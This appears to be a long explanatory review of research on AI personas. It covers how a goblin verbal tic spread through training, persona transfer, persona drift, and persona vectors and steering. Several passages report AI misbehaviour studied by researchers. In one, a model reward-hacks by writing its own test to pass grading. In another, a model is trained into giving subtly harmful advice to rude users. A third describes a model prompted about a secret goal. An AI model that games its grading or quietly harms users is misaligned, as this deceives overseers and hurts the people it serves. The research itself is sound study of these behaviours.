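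Here *η* is the size of the step and *R* is how much better than usual the rewarded reply scored. Each gradient (the terms with ∇) is the direction to move the parameters to make that reply more probable. If the two directions largely agree, rewarding a goblin under the Nerdy prompt makes goblins more likely without that prompt too, but if they are at right angles, it has no effect there. The Nerdy reward can't train the two directions to differ, because it never scores a reply written without the Nerdy prompt. For the same reason, training a model only on emails to the boss doesn't determine where the emoji rule stops applying.

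OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can then strengthen the habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the replies it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the word.

Reusing replies as training data can separate the habit from its persona. If Nerdy replies enter a general fine-tuning dataset without the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to write that way for everyone. With the invented rates above, a dataset with 10% Nerdy replies would average 0.1 × 78 + 0.9 × 1 = 8.7 goblins per 1,000 replies, nearly nine times the ordinary rate. If developers keep only the highest-scoring replies and mentioning creatures raises the score, each round of training data will also contain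 more creatures than the last. Without either process, a model trained on its own replies would roughly keep its existing habits.

OpenAI doesn't specify which of these happened, but it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

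### What the investigation leaves open

OpenAI is describing its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the reward and the training data. OpenAI infers the transfer from two rates that rose together, but this could also have happened if another reward favoured creatures under every prompt, or if the training data was already full of them. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward and counting how often it mentions goblins would test the transfer more directly, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

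The habit may also be older than the training that OpenAI blames. OpenAI concedes that it "may have started earlier" than GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo reported in spring 2026 that some users had been noticing the creatures for at least a year. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces occasionally, so the model must have mentioned goblins before the reward could favour them. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* suggested that the habit came from engineers, who already talk about "gremlins in the machine" when a system misbehaves for hidden reasons, a metaphor that conveys a lot in one word. That could explain the first few mentions, but not why the Nerdy personality brought up the creatures so often.

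Outside evidence supports the trend but not the proposed cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from late April 2026, quotes Arena, a site where people compare models. Arena had plotted the use of creature words across GPT models and confirmed the pattern, though it had given the models no instruction about gremlins. But the person who wrote the post tried for about an hour to get a GPT model to mention a goblin in basic single-turn chats and failed, so the complaint about "almost every conversation" evidently did not describe everyone's experience.

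Counting every mention also mixes tics with legitimate uses. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting two rates: the share of responses that contain the word, and the share that contain at least one unwarranted use of it. OpenAI's published percentages don't make this distinction, so "goblin" counts the same in an answer about Tolkien as in one about tax.

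### The fixes and the next model

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, soon after launching GPT-5.4, and creature mentions fell. The fall could have been large, since going by the earlier figures, total mentions of "goblin" would have dropped by about two thirds if Nerdy users had received ordinary replies instead.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses excluded. Retiring a personality doesn't remove what a model has already learned, whereas a catchphrase in a character card can be deleted from the prompt.

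OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI gives no figures on how well the instruction worked. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who preferred to keep the creatures.

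Users seem to have different complaints about later models. The review by Wu and colleagues covers evidence up to 1 October 2026, including user reports of dense wording and repeated explanations in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's notes on the GPT-6 family discuss stock terminology and awkward phrasing. The absence of goblins from these complaints is only weak evidence that the fix worked, because the reviewers searched for general terms such as "verbal tics" and "slop" and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. It is unknown whether "goblin" has returned to its earlier frequency.

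### Goblins in a controlled experiment

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced part of the goblin case in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They had a model answer thousands of varied questions as a nerdy, playful mentor who always mentions a goblin. When a user asked for the time in Perth, the reply included some ancient goblin wisdom. The researchers then fine-tuned models on these answers, each time with a different system prompt, and counted goblins in replies to new questions. They measured how narrowly the habit stayed with its prompt as

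$$\Delta = B_{\text{training prompt}} - \bar{B}_{\text{other prompts}}$$

where *B* is the percentage of replies that mention a goblin. A habit that appears in 60% of replies under its own prompt and 10% under the others has a *Δ* of 50 points.

When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen's habit of mentioning goblins spread widely to other prompts. It mentioned them in 56.0% of replies under the training prompt and 39.4% under others, a difference (*Δ*) of only 16.6 percentage points. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, *Δ* was 61.9 points, and the habit was almost entirely confined to that persona.

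That seems to count against OpenAI's explanation, but the result depended heavily on the model's earlier training. In another experiment, the researchers first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued that training under a persona.

| Goblin training | Replies with a goblin under the persona | Replies with a goblin under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
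| Persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The top and bottom rows give the most useful comparison. One model already mentioned goblins in 46.4% of its replies under other prompts, and training it under the persona raised this to 68.0%. In a model without the earlier habit, the same training had almost no effect under other prompts. If ChatGPT already tended to mention goblins before the Nerdy training, this result makes it more plausible that the Nerdy reward spread the habit. The objection that the habit started earlier may therefore complete OpenAI's account rather than refute it.

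Zhao and colleagues propose that every persona draws on a shared default persona. In their account, training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default changes the shared part, so the habit spreads, while training under a more distant persona mostly changes what is specific to that persona. Across 15 training prompts and four behaviours, habits spread less when the training prompt produced internal activations further from the default, with average correlations between distance and narrowness of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

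The goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning on examples that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the word was only one feature of some rewarded replies. The researchers did use reinforcement learning to study reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated. They trained Qwen on coding problems under a prompt describing an expert Python programmer, and a flaw in the grading let the model supply its own test and pass automatically. Qwen exploited the flaw in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. A habit rewarded under one prompt can therefore spread fully to others, at least when the training prompt is this ordinary.

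Their remedy is to penalize the model during training for changing how it replies when there is no system prompt, much as C3PO preserves a model's original replies to unrelated requests. With this penalty, a model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 61.0% of replies under that prompt and 4.5% under others. Reward hacking fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, including the one used in training, while most of the improvement in coding remained. Nobody has reported trying the method on a personality in a large commercial model.

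### Habits learned from fictional people

A model can also absorb habits from characters it writes about. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this by fine-tuning models on short synthetic stories about human characters. Each training example pairs a user's request for a story with the assistant's story. The paper then checks whether, in ordinary chats that have nothing to do with stories, the assistant behaves like those characters.

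In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories in which a knowledgeable person helps someone with an everyday problem. In 100 of them, or 1.7%, the other person suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

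The researchers also tested whether a preference could transfer when no character states it. They wrote 4,000 stories in which a helper assists someone with either a spreadsheet or an emotional problem. The helpers give good spreadsheet advice, but the narration suggests that they dislike this work and like giving emotional support. One helper's fingers pause over the keyboard as though the air had turned thick. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose the spreadsheet task 16% of the time when offered both kinds. It chose the spreadsheet 43% of the time after neutral stories and 66% after stories with the preferences reversed. Copying phrases can't explain this result, because the characters never say which task they prefer.

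The experiments closest to the goblin case tested which of two characters' habits the assistant would adopt. Half of 8,000 stories featured a helpful character who starts talking about bees when told not to do something. The other half featured a dismissive character who talks about crows in the same situation. The researchers also ran the experiment with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn. In chats, the assistant adopted the helpful character's animal in about 50% of cases and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a polite person asking for help replaced the dismissive character, the rates were roughly 30% for the helpful character's animal and 20% for the polite person's.

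Some of the resemblances that affect whether a model adopts a character's quirk are hard to guess. In stories that were identical except for the university on a helper's mug or sweatshirt, GPT-4.1 adopted the helper's quirk 49.6% of the time when the university was elite and 21.7% of the time when it was not. The cause is unknown, but the assistant may share some trait with people from elite universities, such as technical expertise.

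By this logic, habits trained into a "wise AI mentor" should pass easily to a helpful assistant, yet in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, goblins almost never appeared without the Nerdy line in the prompt. The prompts may explain the difference. A persona prompt gives the model a cue to attach the habit to, whereas the stories were replies to ordinary requests, with no such cue. The stories were also far more uniform than the data developers normally use. When the researchers mixed them with text resembling a base model's usual training data, the competing habits transferred much more weakly.

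Personas other than the default assistant also had habits. When a system prompt told the trained model to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's animal, although the prompt mentioned no animal. A newly assigned persona may therefore have habits that its description doesn't mention, because training has linked them to similar characters. For example, if Isla's makers called her playful and she began mentioning goblins, they might find nothing in her prompt to explain it.

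## Whether the persona changes decisions and how long it lasts

A persona should affect what the model does, not only add goblins and catchphrases to its replies. If Isla's makers want a tutor who lets students work things out, it matters more that she withholds the next line of the proof when a student begs for it than that she says "Ahoy!"

### Removing the persona in the middle of a story

Zhang and colleagues measured what a persona contributes to a choice by having the same model choose again without it. Their system, ANIMASK, does this inside stories, where characters want different things and their choices have consequences. The researchers used 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and kept only texts that none of the tested models could continue from memory. Each story goes through four steps:

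1. **Freezing.** A language model picks a point 50 to 70% of the way through the text. It turns everything before that point into a description of the world and a card for each main character, with traits, speech habits, relationships, secrets, goals and memories. The author's ending stays hidden.
2. **Replay.** One model plays all the main characters from there, with the character's card in every prompt. Other models play the minor characters and work out the consequences of each action, but nothing steers the plot.
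3. **Interviews.** At five points, a copy of each character answers nine questions, each in two wordings, about its knowledge, relationships and traits. A judge model marks the answers against the card, and they never enter the story.
4. **Removal.** At each decision with consequences, the model chooses again. It sees the same story so far, but the card now contains only the character's name, location and factual memories.

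The judge places every action on a five-step scale of force: yield, hold, press, oppose and cross. "Cross" means crossing a line through force, threats, theft or deception. The judge also decides from the card which step fits the persona, without seeing what the character did. It may accept one neighbouring step too.

Two measures follow. Adherence is the share of decisions in which the character acts within what the persona allows. Efficacy is the share in which it does so and would have acted differently without the persona:

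$$\text{adherence} = \Pr[y \in I] \qquad \text{efficacy} = \Pr[y \in I,\ y^0 \neq y]$$

Here *I* is the set of steps that the card supports, *y* is the step the character took, and *y⁰* is the step the model took with the persona removed. Suppose a harbour inspector, whose card makes her relentless about safety, takes 20 decisions:

| | Action fits the persona | Action doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
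| Same step without the persona | 13 | 2 |
| Different step without the persona | 3 | 2 |

Her adherence is 16/20 = 0.80, but her efficacy is 3/20 = 0.15. In 13 decisions her behavior matched her card, but the model would have been just as forceful without the card.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and collected 3,846 decisions. Average interview scores ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100 and typically didn't fall as the story went on. The researchers then analysed the 2,824 decisions made by characters who had passed the interview check. Adherence ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 and efficacy from 0.07 to 0.18. In about three-quarters of choices, the model's default action already fitted the persona. When it didn't, five of the models followed the persona 54 to 68% of the time, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so 36% of the time.

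A character's actions can differ greatly from its interview answers. The card for one character, Isolde, places her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she affirmed this perfectly in every interview. But when her persona called for forceful action, she backed down, as did the model without her card. Across all the characters, trait scores in the interviews had almost no relationship with efficacy (correlations of −0.22 to 0.09). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly every character scored close to the maximum, leaving little variation to correlate with efficacy.

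Efficacy probably understates the persona's influence. The story so far was written with the card in place, so removing the card at one decision doesn't remove the persona's earlier effects. The scale also misses differences between actions of equal force. Chance, however, inflates efficacy, because a model may take different steps on two runs of the same prompt, and some of those differences would count as the persona's effect.

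The replayed stories also stalled. The central tension resolves in 39 of the 40 originals, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses. The stories stalled even more when GPT-5.5 replayed them without personas, so the personas did push events along somewhat.

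### What a model reports and what it does

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues looked for a similar gap using experiments from psychology. They gave 12 chat models either an ordinary prompt or a persona, and wrote each persona in three styles. Models with an agreeable persona took a sycophancy test. Each model answered a moral dilemma that has no correct answer, then was shown the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and the test recorded whether it changed its answer. Models with a self-controlled persona played a risk game in which they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earned points and bad cards lost them.

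The analysis used logistic regression to measure how well the results predict whether the model had the persona. A coefficient *β* means that a rise of one standard deviation in a measure multiplies the odds that the persona was present by *e^β*. For self-reported agreeableness, *β* was 3.95, which multiplies the odds by about 52, while for sycophancy it was 0.03, which multiplies them by 1.03. Across the three prompt styles, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and was only sometimes statistically significant. The coefficients for risk-taking were never significant.

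Two behaviours are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and the expected effects may be small anyway. An agreeable person doesn't necessarily change their mind about a moral dilemma when a stranger disagrees. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20 even in people. They therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as turning over cards carefully in a particular game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, Big Five answers predicted almost nothing, but stated intentions and related attitudes predicted behaviour about as well as intentions do in people. Their average correlation with behaviour was 0.40 across three of the four tasks.

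When models stated their intentions in one conversation and were tested in another, most of the agreement between intentions and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy but remained for implicit bias. Some of that agreement evidently depends on the model's earlier answers still being in its context. Persona prompts made the models' self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

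Models' self-reports are unreliable even without an assigned persona. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote questions about habits that chatbots really have, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. On average, the models' answers had a correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of the models' behaviour. A persona's large effect on questionnaire answers is therefore poor evidence that it will affect anything else.

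### The chair who operates at once

Some personas change decisions a great deal. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a hospital department of seven agents that discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. Every run used the same reports on each patient and the same risk assessments, and changed only the prompts for the chair, who makes the decision, and the chair's deputy. The researchers wrote each persona once as rules of conduct and once as personality traits, with no mention of surgery, tests or the patient's family.

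| Chair | "Operate now", persona written as rules | "Operate now", persona written as traits |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 57% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 77.5% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% |

The rules alone would be weak evidence about personas, because the autocratic chair's rules were to decide quickly and reject objections. The traits are better evidence. Describing the chair as someone whose self-esteem depends on being right still produced 57% of the autocratic effect, and describing it as anxious about blame produced 76% of the avoidant effect. The main effects kept their direction when the researchers reworded the rules or changed the model that played the chair and deputy, though they tested this on only ten cases.

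The personas mostly changed when the chair chose to operate. The chair still planned surgery in at least 88% of decisions in every condition, but the avoidant chair usually ordered more tests first. The rules also produced some behaviour that the traits alone did not. The avoidant chair involved the family in 78% of runs under the rules, compared with 7.5% under the traits. The autocratic chair included a backup plan in only 40% of runs under the rules, but in all runs under the traits.

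One case comes close to overexpression in a decision. A 75-year-old man had worsening balance, a compressed spinal cord and signs of excess fluid in the brain. Without a persona, the chair reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair, following its rules, chose immediate surgery every time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors did operate on his neck first, but his walking kept getting worse, and they later treated the fluid.

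With the autocratic and avoidant personas, repeated runs agreed in 85% and 90% of all cases, instead of 50%. But nearly every decision went the same way under these personas, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. Assigned profiles can likewise have too much influence on survey answers. Bai and colleagues had no data on how often real autocratic surgeons operate at once, so the study can't show whether the autocratic persona's rate of 93% is too high.

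A job title seems to change decisions less. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) gave 100 cancer cases to GPT-5 and asked it to respond as a surgeon, a medical oncologist and a radiation oncologist. Between 94 and 99% of its replies contained the specialty's language, but all three roles gave the same recommendation in 72 cases. The roles also agreed with a real hospital board at similar rates, from 78 to 84%. This consistency may be appropriate, because a surgeon who recommends chemotherapy to a patient who needs it is still acting as a surgeon, and each case came with one agreed answer for all specialties.

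A persona's title can affect how well a model performs. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) reports that medical personas improved accuracy on critical-care tasks by up to about 20% and reduced performance in primary care by a similar amount.

The most likely explanation for these studies' different results is that a persona has the most influence when it describes a way of deciding and the model has no firm preference. Without a persona, the chair was almost evenly split between operating now and doing more tests, so impatience or fear of blame could change its decision. In ANIMASK, the model's default usually fitted the persona already. No one has tested this by giving a model the same persona for a series of choices on which its default preference ranges from weak to strong.

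### How a persona fades

A persona's influence can also change during a conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the boastful hunter Gaston and the computer HAL 9000, and ran each conversation for more than 100 rounds. In persona-directed dialogues, an interviewer asked the character about its childhood, work and opinions. In goal-oriented dialogues, the model answered questions from real chatbot users, who wanted help with things like a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon.

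The researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from its start to its end, and asked the same test questions at each point. This let them compare a character's first answer with its answer to the same question after 100 rounds. A judge model also scored every reply in the dialogues from 1 to 5 for the character's knowledge, its style and whether it stayed in role. Other tests covered personality, instruction following and refusals.

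All three scores fell, and they fell faster in the goal-oriented dialogues. The models' measured personalities moved away from the characters' and towards those the models showed with no persona. When playing the vampire Lestat, Gemma 3 27B initially gave an in-character answer to a question about how to hurt someone, but after 102 rounds of interview it flatly refused. The personas faded in every model, though less in the larger ones. All seven models are now well behind the frontier.

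The wording of the replies shows the change most directly. A program searched the first answers for sets of words that distinguished a character from the default assistant. For Gaston, it found "Magnificent" and the combination of "Gaston" and "fights", while the default assistant's patterns included "As an AI". Over the conversation, the characters' patterns became rarer and the assistant's became more common. A second search at the end found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns.

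This supports the idea that a persona shows most strongly just after someone assigns it, but it doesn't show that the early replies are excessive. The judge gave its top mark for style to a reply that "strongly reflects the character's personality and values in all aspects", so a reply that overdid the character could score 5. A later drop could mean that the model had lost the character or that it had stopped exaggerating it. For example, if Gaston boasts in every early reply but only one in ten later ones, the later portrayal may be better. His description also included his catchphrase, "No one fights like Gaston", so part of what faded was copied text.

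Personas don't fade in every setting. In ANIMASK, the interview scores stayed level. This may be because the system put the character's card in every prompt, the stories lasted a median of only 18 rounds, and the interviews asked about the character directly. The tested models were also newer.

The usual explanation for fading is that the persona's description makes up a shrinking share of the text the model must consider. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) traces this idea to work by Li and others in 2024, which found substantial drift within eight rounds. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that result came from an old model, LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself.

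Models can also drift away from their default assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* reports that they often did so in long conversations about philosophy or therapy, but generally stayed stable in coding conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) did find drift in coding, but in much longer sessions where the model worked as an agent. Some of its 23 models drifted almost immediately, and others only after tens of steps. A long conversation can therefore move a model towards the assistant or away from it, depending on the topic.

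A direct test of early overexpression would need an invented character and a level of expression fixed in advance for each question. For Isla, it could use the question about the train, where the right amount of seafaring is none, and compare three conditions:

- Isla's description is in the prompt from the start, and the student asks about the train in rounds 1, 10, 50 and 100.
- The student talks to the default assistant for 50 rounds before the description appears, then asks about the train.
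- The description is there from the start and appears again after round 50, just before the question.

The last two conditions put the description equally close to the question, but it is new in only one of them. If Isla says "Ahoy!" much more often in that condition, the description's newness matters. If the rates in the two conditions are the same, and higher than when the description appears only at the start, how recently the model received the text matters instead. The earlier rounds would also contain Isla's replies in one condition and the assistant's in the other, so the researchers would have to check whether those replies caused any difference between the rates.

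### Poor integration or a cautious default

Even an integrated persona shouldn't change every choice, so a vivid voice with little effect on choices doesn't necessarily mean the persona is superficial. Isla should give the same departure time as any other assistant, and ANIMASK would count that as adherence without efficacy. Cases where the persona's choice differs from the default are more informative, and in those cases five of the six models followed the persona more often than not.

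Caution partly explains the failures. The default was less forceful than the persona called for at one decision in six, and more forceful at one in ten. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time. The surgical chairs who wouldn't drop the backup plan without an explicit rule are another example, and Bai and colleagues suggest that safety training may suppress such behaviour. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) found in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* that models also had trouble sounding antagonistic, careless or neurotic consistently across essays, posts and chats, so the default can weaken a disagreeable character's voice as well as its choices.

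Caution can't explain everything. When an ANIMASK persona called for yielding, the character did something more forceful 33% of the time, and when it called for holding back, 28% of the time. These cases were rare, and a judge can only err about "yield" in the more forceful direction, because it is the mildest option on the scale. Still, the figures look more like a pull towards the middle of the scale than a pull towards safety. In *The Personality Illusion*, a self-controlled persona called for prudence in a card game but didn't reliably change risk-taking. Caution doesn't easily explain this either, since safety training has no obvious reason to resist prudence.

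Both explanations, the model's safety limits and poor integration of the persona, probably apply, in proportions that depend on the character. When a villain backs down, the cause may be the model's safety limits, and a developer may be glad of it. When a gentle character presses too hard, or a tutor promises to let students think and then supplies the proof, that is better evidence of poor integration, because no safety limit prevents the model from acting in character. Observing the model's choices can't settle whether it represents a character's beliefs differently from its own. That question requires studies of its activations.

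## How models represent an assigned identity

Three accounts of how a model plays a character suggest different reasons why it might overdo the part. In the first, the model continues a text as the described character would. In the second, training has picked out one character, the assistant, and every assigned persona starts from it. In the third, traits correspond to directions in the model's activations, and a trait can be too strongly activated. The accounts are compatible because they describe the same process at different levels. None was designed to explain overexpression, so we largely have to infer what each predicts about it.

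### A character in a continuing text

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a prompt that describes a character to the opening of a script. The most plausible next line is what someone who fits the description would say. The model's representation of such people comes from the novels, screenplays, biographies and other text it was trained on.

This suggests one cause of overexpression. If a novel introduces a tutor by mentioning her ten years at sea, she will probably talk about the sea, so a model that continues the text in the usual way would make Isla do the same.

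Shanahan and colleagues add that the model never settles on a single character. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model has to think of an object. It doesn't choose one at the start. If the player asks it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Similarly, a persona is a range of possible characters, some more probable than others, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. In symbols,

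$$P(k \mid c) \propto P(c \mid k)\,P(k)$$

where *k* is a possible character and *c* is the text so far. Suppose that only two characters are possible: an ordinary tutor who once worked at sea, with a starting probability of 95%, and a comic sea dog who teaches, with 5%. Descriptions of the tutor mention the sea 2% of the time, and descriptions of the sea dog 80% of the time. Once the prompt mentions the sea, the probability of the sea dog is

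$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.95} \approx 0.68$$

Suppose the sea dog says "Ahoy!" in 60% of replies and the tutor in 1%. If the first reply contains it, the sea dog's probability rises above 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show how one line of a description could produce a caricature and how early exaggeration could reinforce itself.

The same reasoning can explain why personas fade. A student's plain questions are also part of the text, and they make an ordinary assistant a more likely speaker than a sailor. Because this account can explain both exaggerated and fading personas, it predicts little until someone measures the probabilities.

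### One character selected by training

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to post-training, which is everything developers do after pretraining. They propose that a model learns a distribution over personas in pretraining and that post-training updates this distribution. Each post-training example raises the probability of assistant personas that would have given that reply and lowers the probability of those that wouldn't. The result is still a distribution, so a prompt can shift it further.

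An assigned persona would therefore keep some of the assistant's habits. It might show too little of a trait that conflicts with those habits, as when characters in ANIMASK's stories held back from forceful actions. It might also show too much of a harmless trait. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that one persona plays another, as an actor does. An assistant trained to follow instructions might play Isla with a nautical remark in every reply to show that it is obeying.

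Some of the evidence from Marks and colleagues resembles caricature. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued it with "making paperclips", a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. The model seems to have filled in an unspecified part of the character with a familiar stereotype.

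Another test suggests that the assistant's preferences can affect text in other voices. In a user's message, a coin flip would lead to a question about dice if it landed heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped before giving the result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. In *Story Imprinting*, the assistant more readily adopted the habits of characters who resembled it, which also fits this account.

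Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. It is also hard to refute, because they attribute some odd behaviour to the model simulating its character badly. If a reply overdoes Isla, the model could be simulating a caricature well or a real person badly, and the reply alone wouldn't show which.

### Traits as directions

At each layer of a network, the activations for one token (a word or part of a word) form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. A persona vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a way to find such vectors in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, describe the steps:

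1. A language model reads a description of the trait. It then writes five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, along with 40 questions and a scoring guide.
2. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. The researchers average the activations over the replies that express the trait, and separately over those that suppress it.
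4. They subtract the second average from the first.

In the notation of *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which uses the same method, the vector at layer *l* is

$$v_l = \bar{a}_l(Y^+) - \bar{a}_l(Y^-)$$

where *Y⁺* and *Y⁻* are the two sets of replies and *ā* is the average activation. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the vector as it writes each token *t*:

$$\tilde{a}_l(t) = a_l(t) + \alpha v_l$$

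A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. For example, suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it. The vector is the difference, (2, −1). Adding half of it (*α* = 0.5) to an activation of (1, 1) gives (2, 0.5), and subtracting half (*α* = −0.5) gives (0, 1.5).

Chen and colleagues found vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, adding these vectors produced the corresponding behaviour, and system prompts, examples and training also moved activations along them. The "evil" vector could be broken down into narrower patterns for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. A single vector can therefore combine several cues that a reader would recognise as separate.

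If traits work this way, overexpression could result from too large a step. Feng, Zhao and colleagues made vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait and had a judge model score the steered replies from 0 to 100. The table shows results for four of the ten vectors.

| Trait | *α* = −1 | *α* = 0 | *α* = 1 | *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
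| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Steps of the same size changed the traits by different amounts. Dependability was already near its maximum. Self-interest barely rose, which the researchers attribute to the model's safety training.

### Adding and subtracting traits

Feng, Zhao and colleagues also combined vectors. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness on a test based on everyday scenarios. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

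They describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal (at right angles), so that changing one trait barely affects the others. However, their own vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point partly in the same direction. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) also cites work by Bhandari and others that found Big Five steering directions to be dependent on one another. Such overlap could cause overexpression. For example, if two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a developer who adds one unit of each moves the activations 1.5 units along each.

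The system can also choose a strength for each trait before every reply. Judges preferred these replies to unsteered ones in up to 91% of comparisons. In one example, an association invites Marcus, a food truck owner, to its meetings. He is overwhelmed, and his reply should sound stressed but respectful. The unsteered reply thanks the association and mentions a queue of customers. The steered one begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and mentions a failing generator and a troublesome health inspector. It arguably overexpresses the persona, since it sounds more stressed but less respectful and brings in two of the background troubles from his profile, equipment failures and permits.

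A direction that predicts a trait well may still control it poorly. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then found the directions in its activations that best predicted their scores. These directions separated adjectives typical of the high and low ends of each trait. Adding them changed which statements about extraversion the model chose from a list, but had limited influence on open-ended writing, and other text in the prompt easily overrode their effect. Frising and Balcells added the directions only at the last token of the input, whereas Feng, Zhao and colleagues steered throughout the reply, which may explain some of the difference in results.

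### Golden Gate Claude

In 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that was preoccupied with the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that researchers had found a feature, a combination of neurons that activates when the model processes text about the bridge or a picture of it, and had increased the feature's activation. When someone asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

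Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge when it was irrelevant because researchers had directly raised the bridge feature, whatever the user asked. The result looks just like a badly overexpressed persona, but Anthropic stressed that the change involved neither play-acting nor a system prompt. With a system prompt, the model has to determine how much each line should affect each word it writes.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this difference. They took replies that Llama-3.2-3B had written under a prompt asking for sycophancy and ran them back through the model with and without that prompt. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave the prompt's effect on each token. This effect was large for some tokens and close to zero for others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. Ordinary steering left the activations at the layer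 where it was applied further from the prompted activations than no steering did, although later layers partly corrected this.

Steering worked better when its strength varied from token to token. When the researchers steered at one layer, the average score for three traits in that model rose from 79.3 to 91.1 at the same level of coherence. The advantage was small or absent when they steered at every layer. For several formatting instructions, a single direction couldn't reproduce the prompt's effect even with variable strength.

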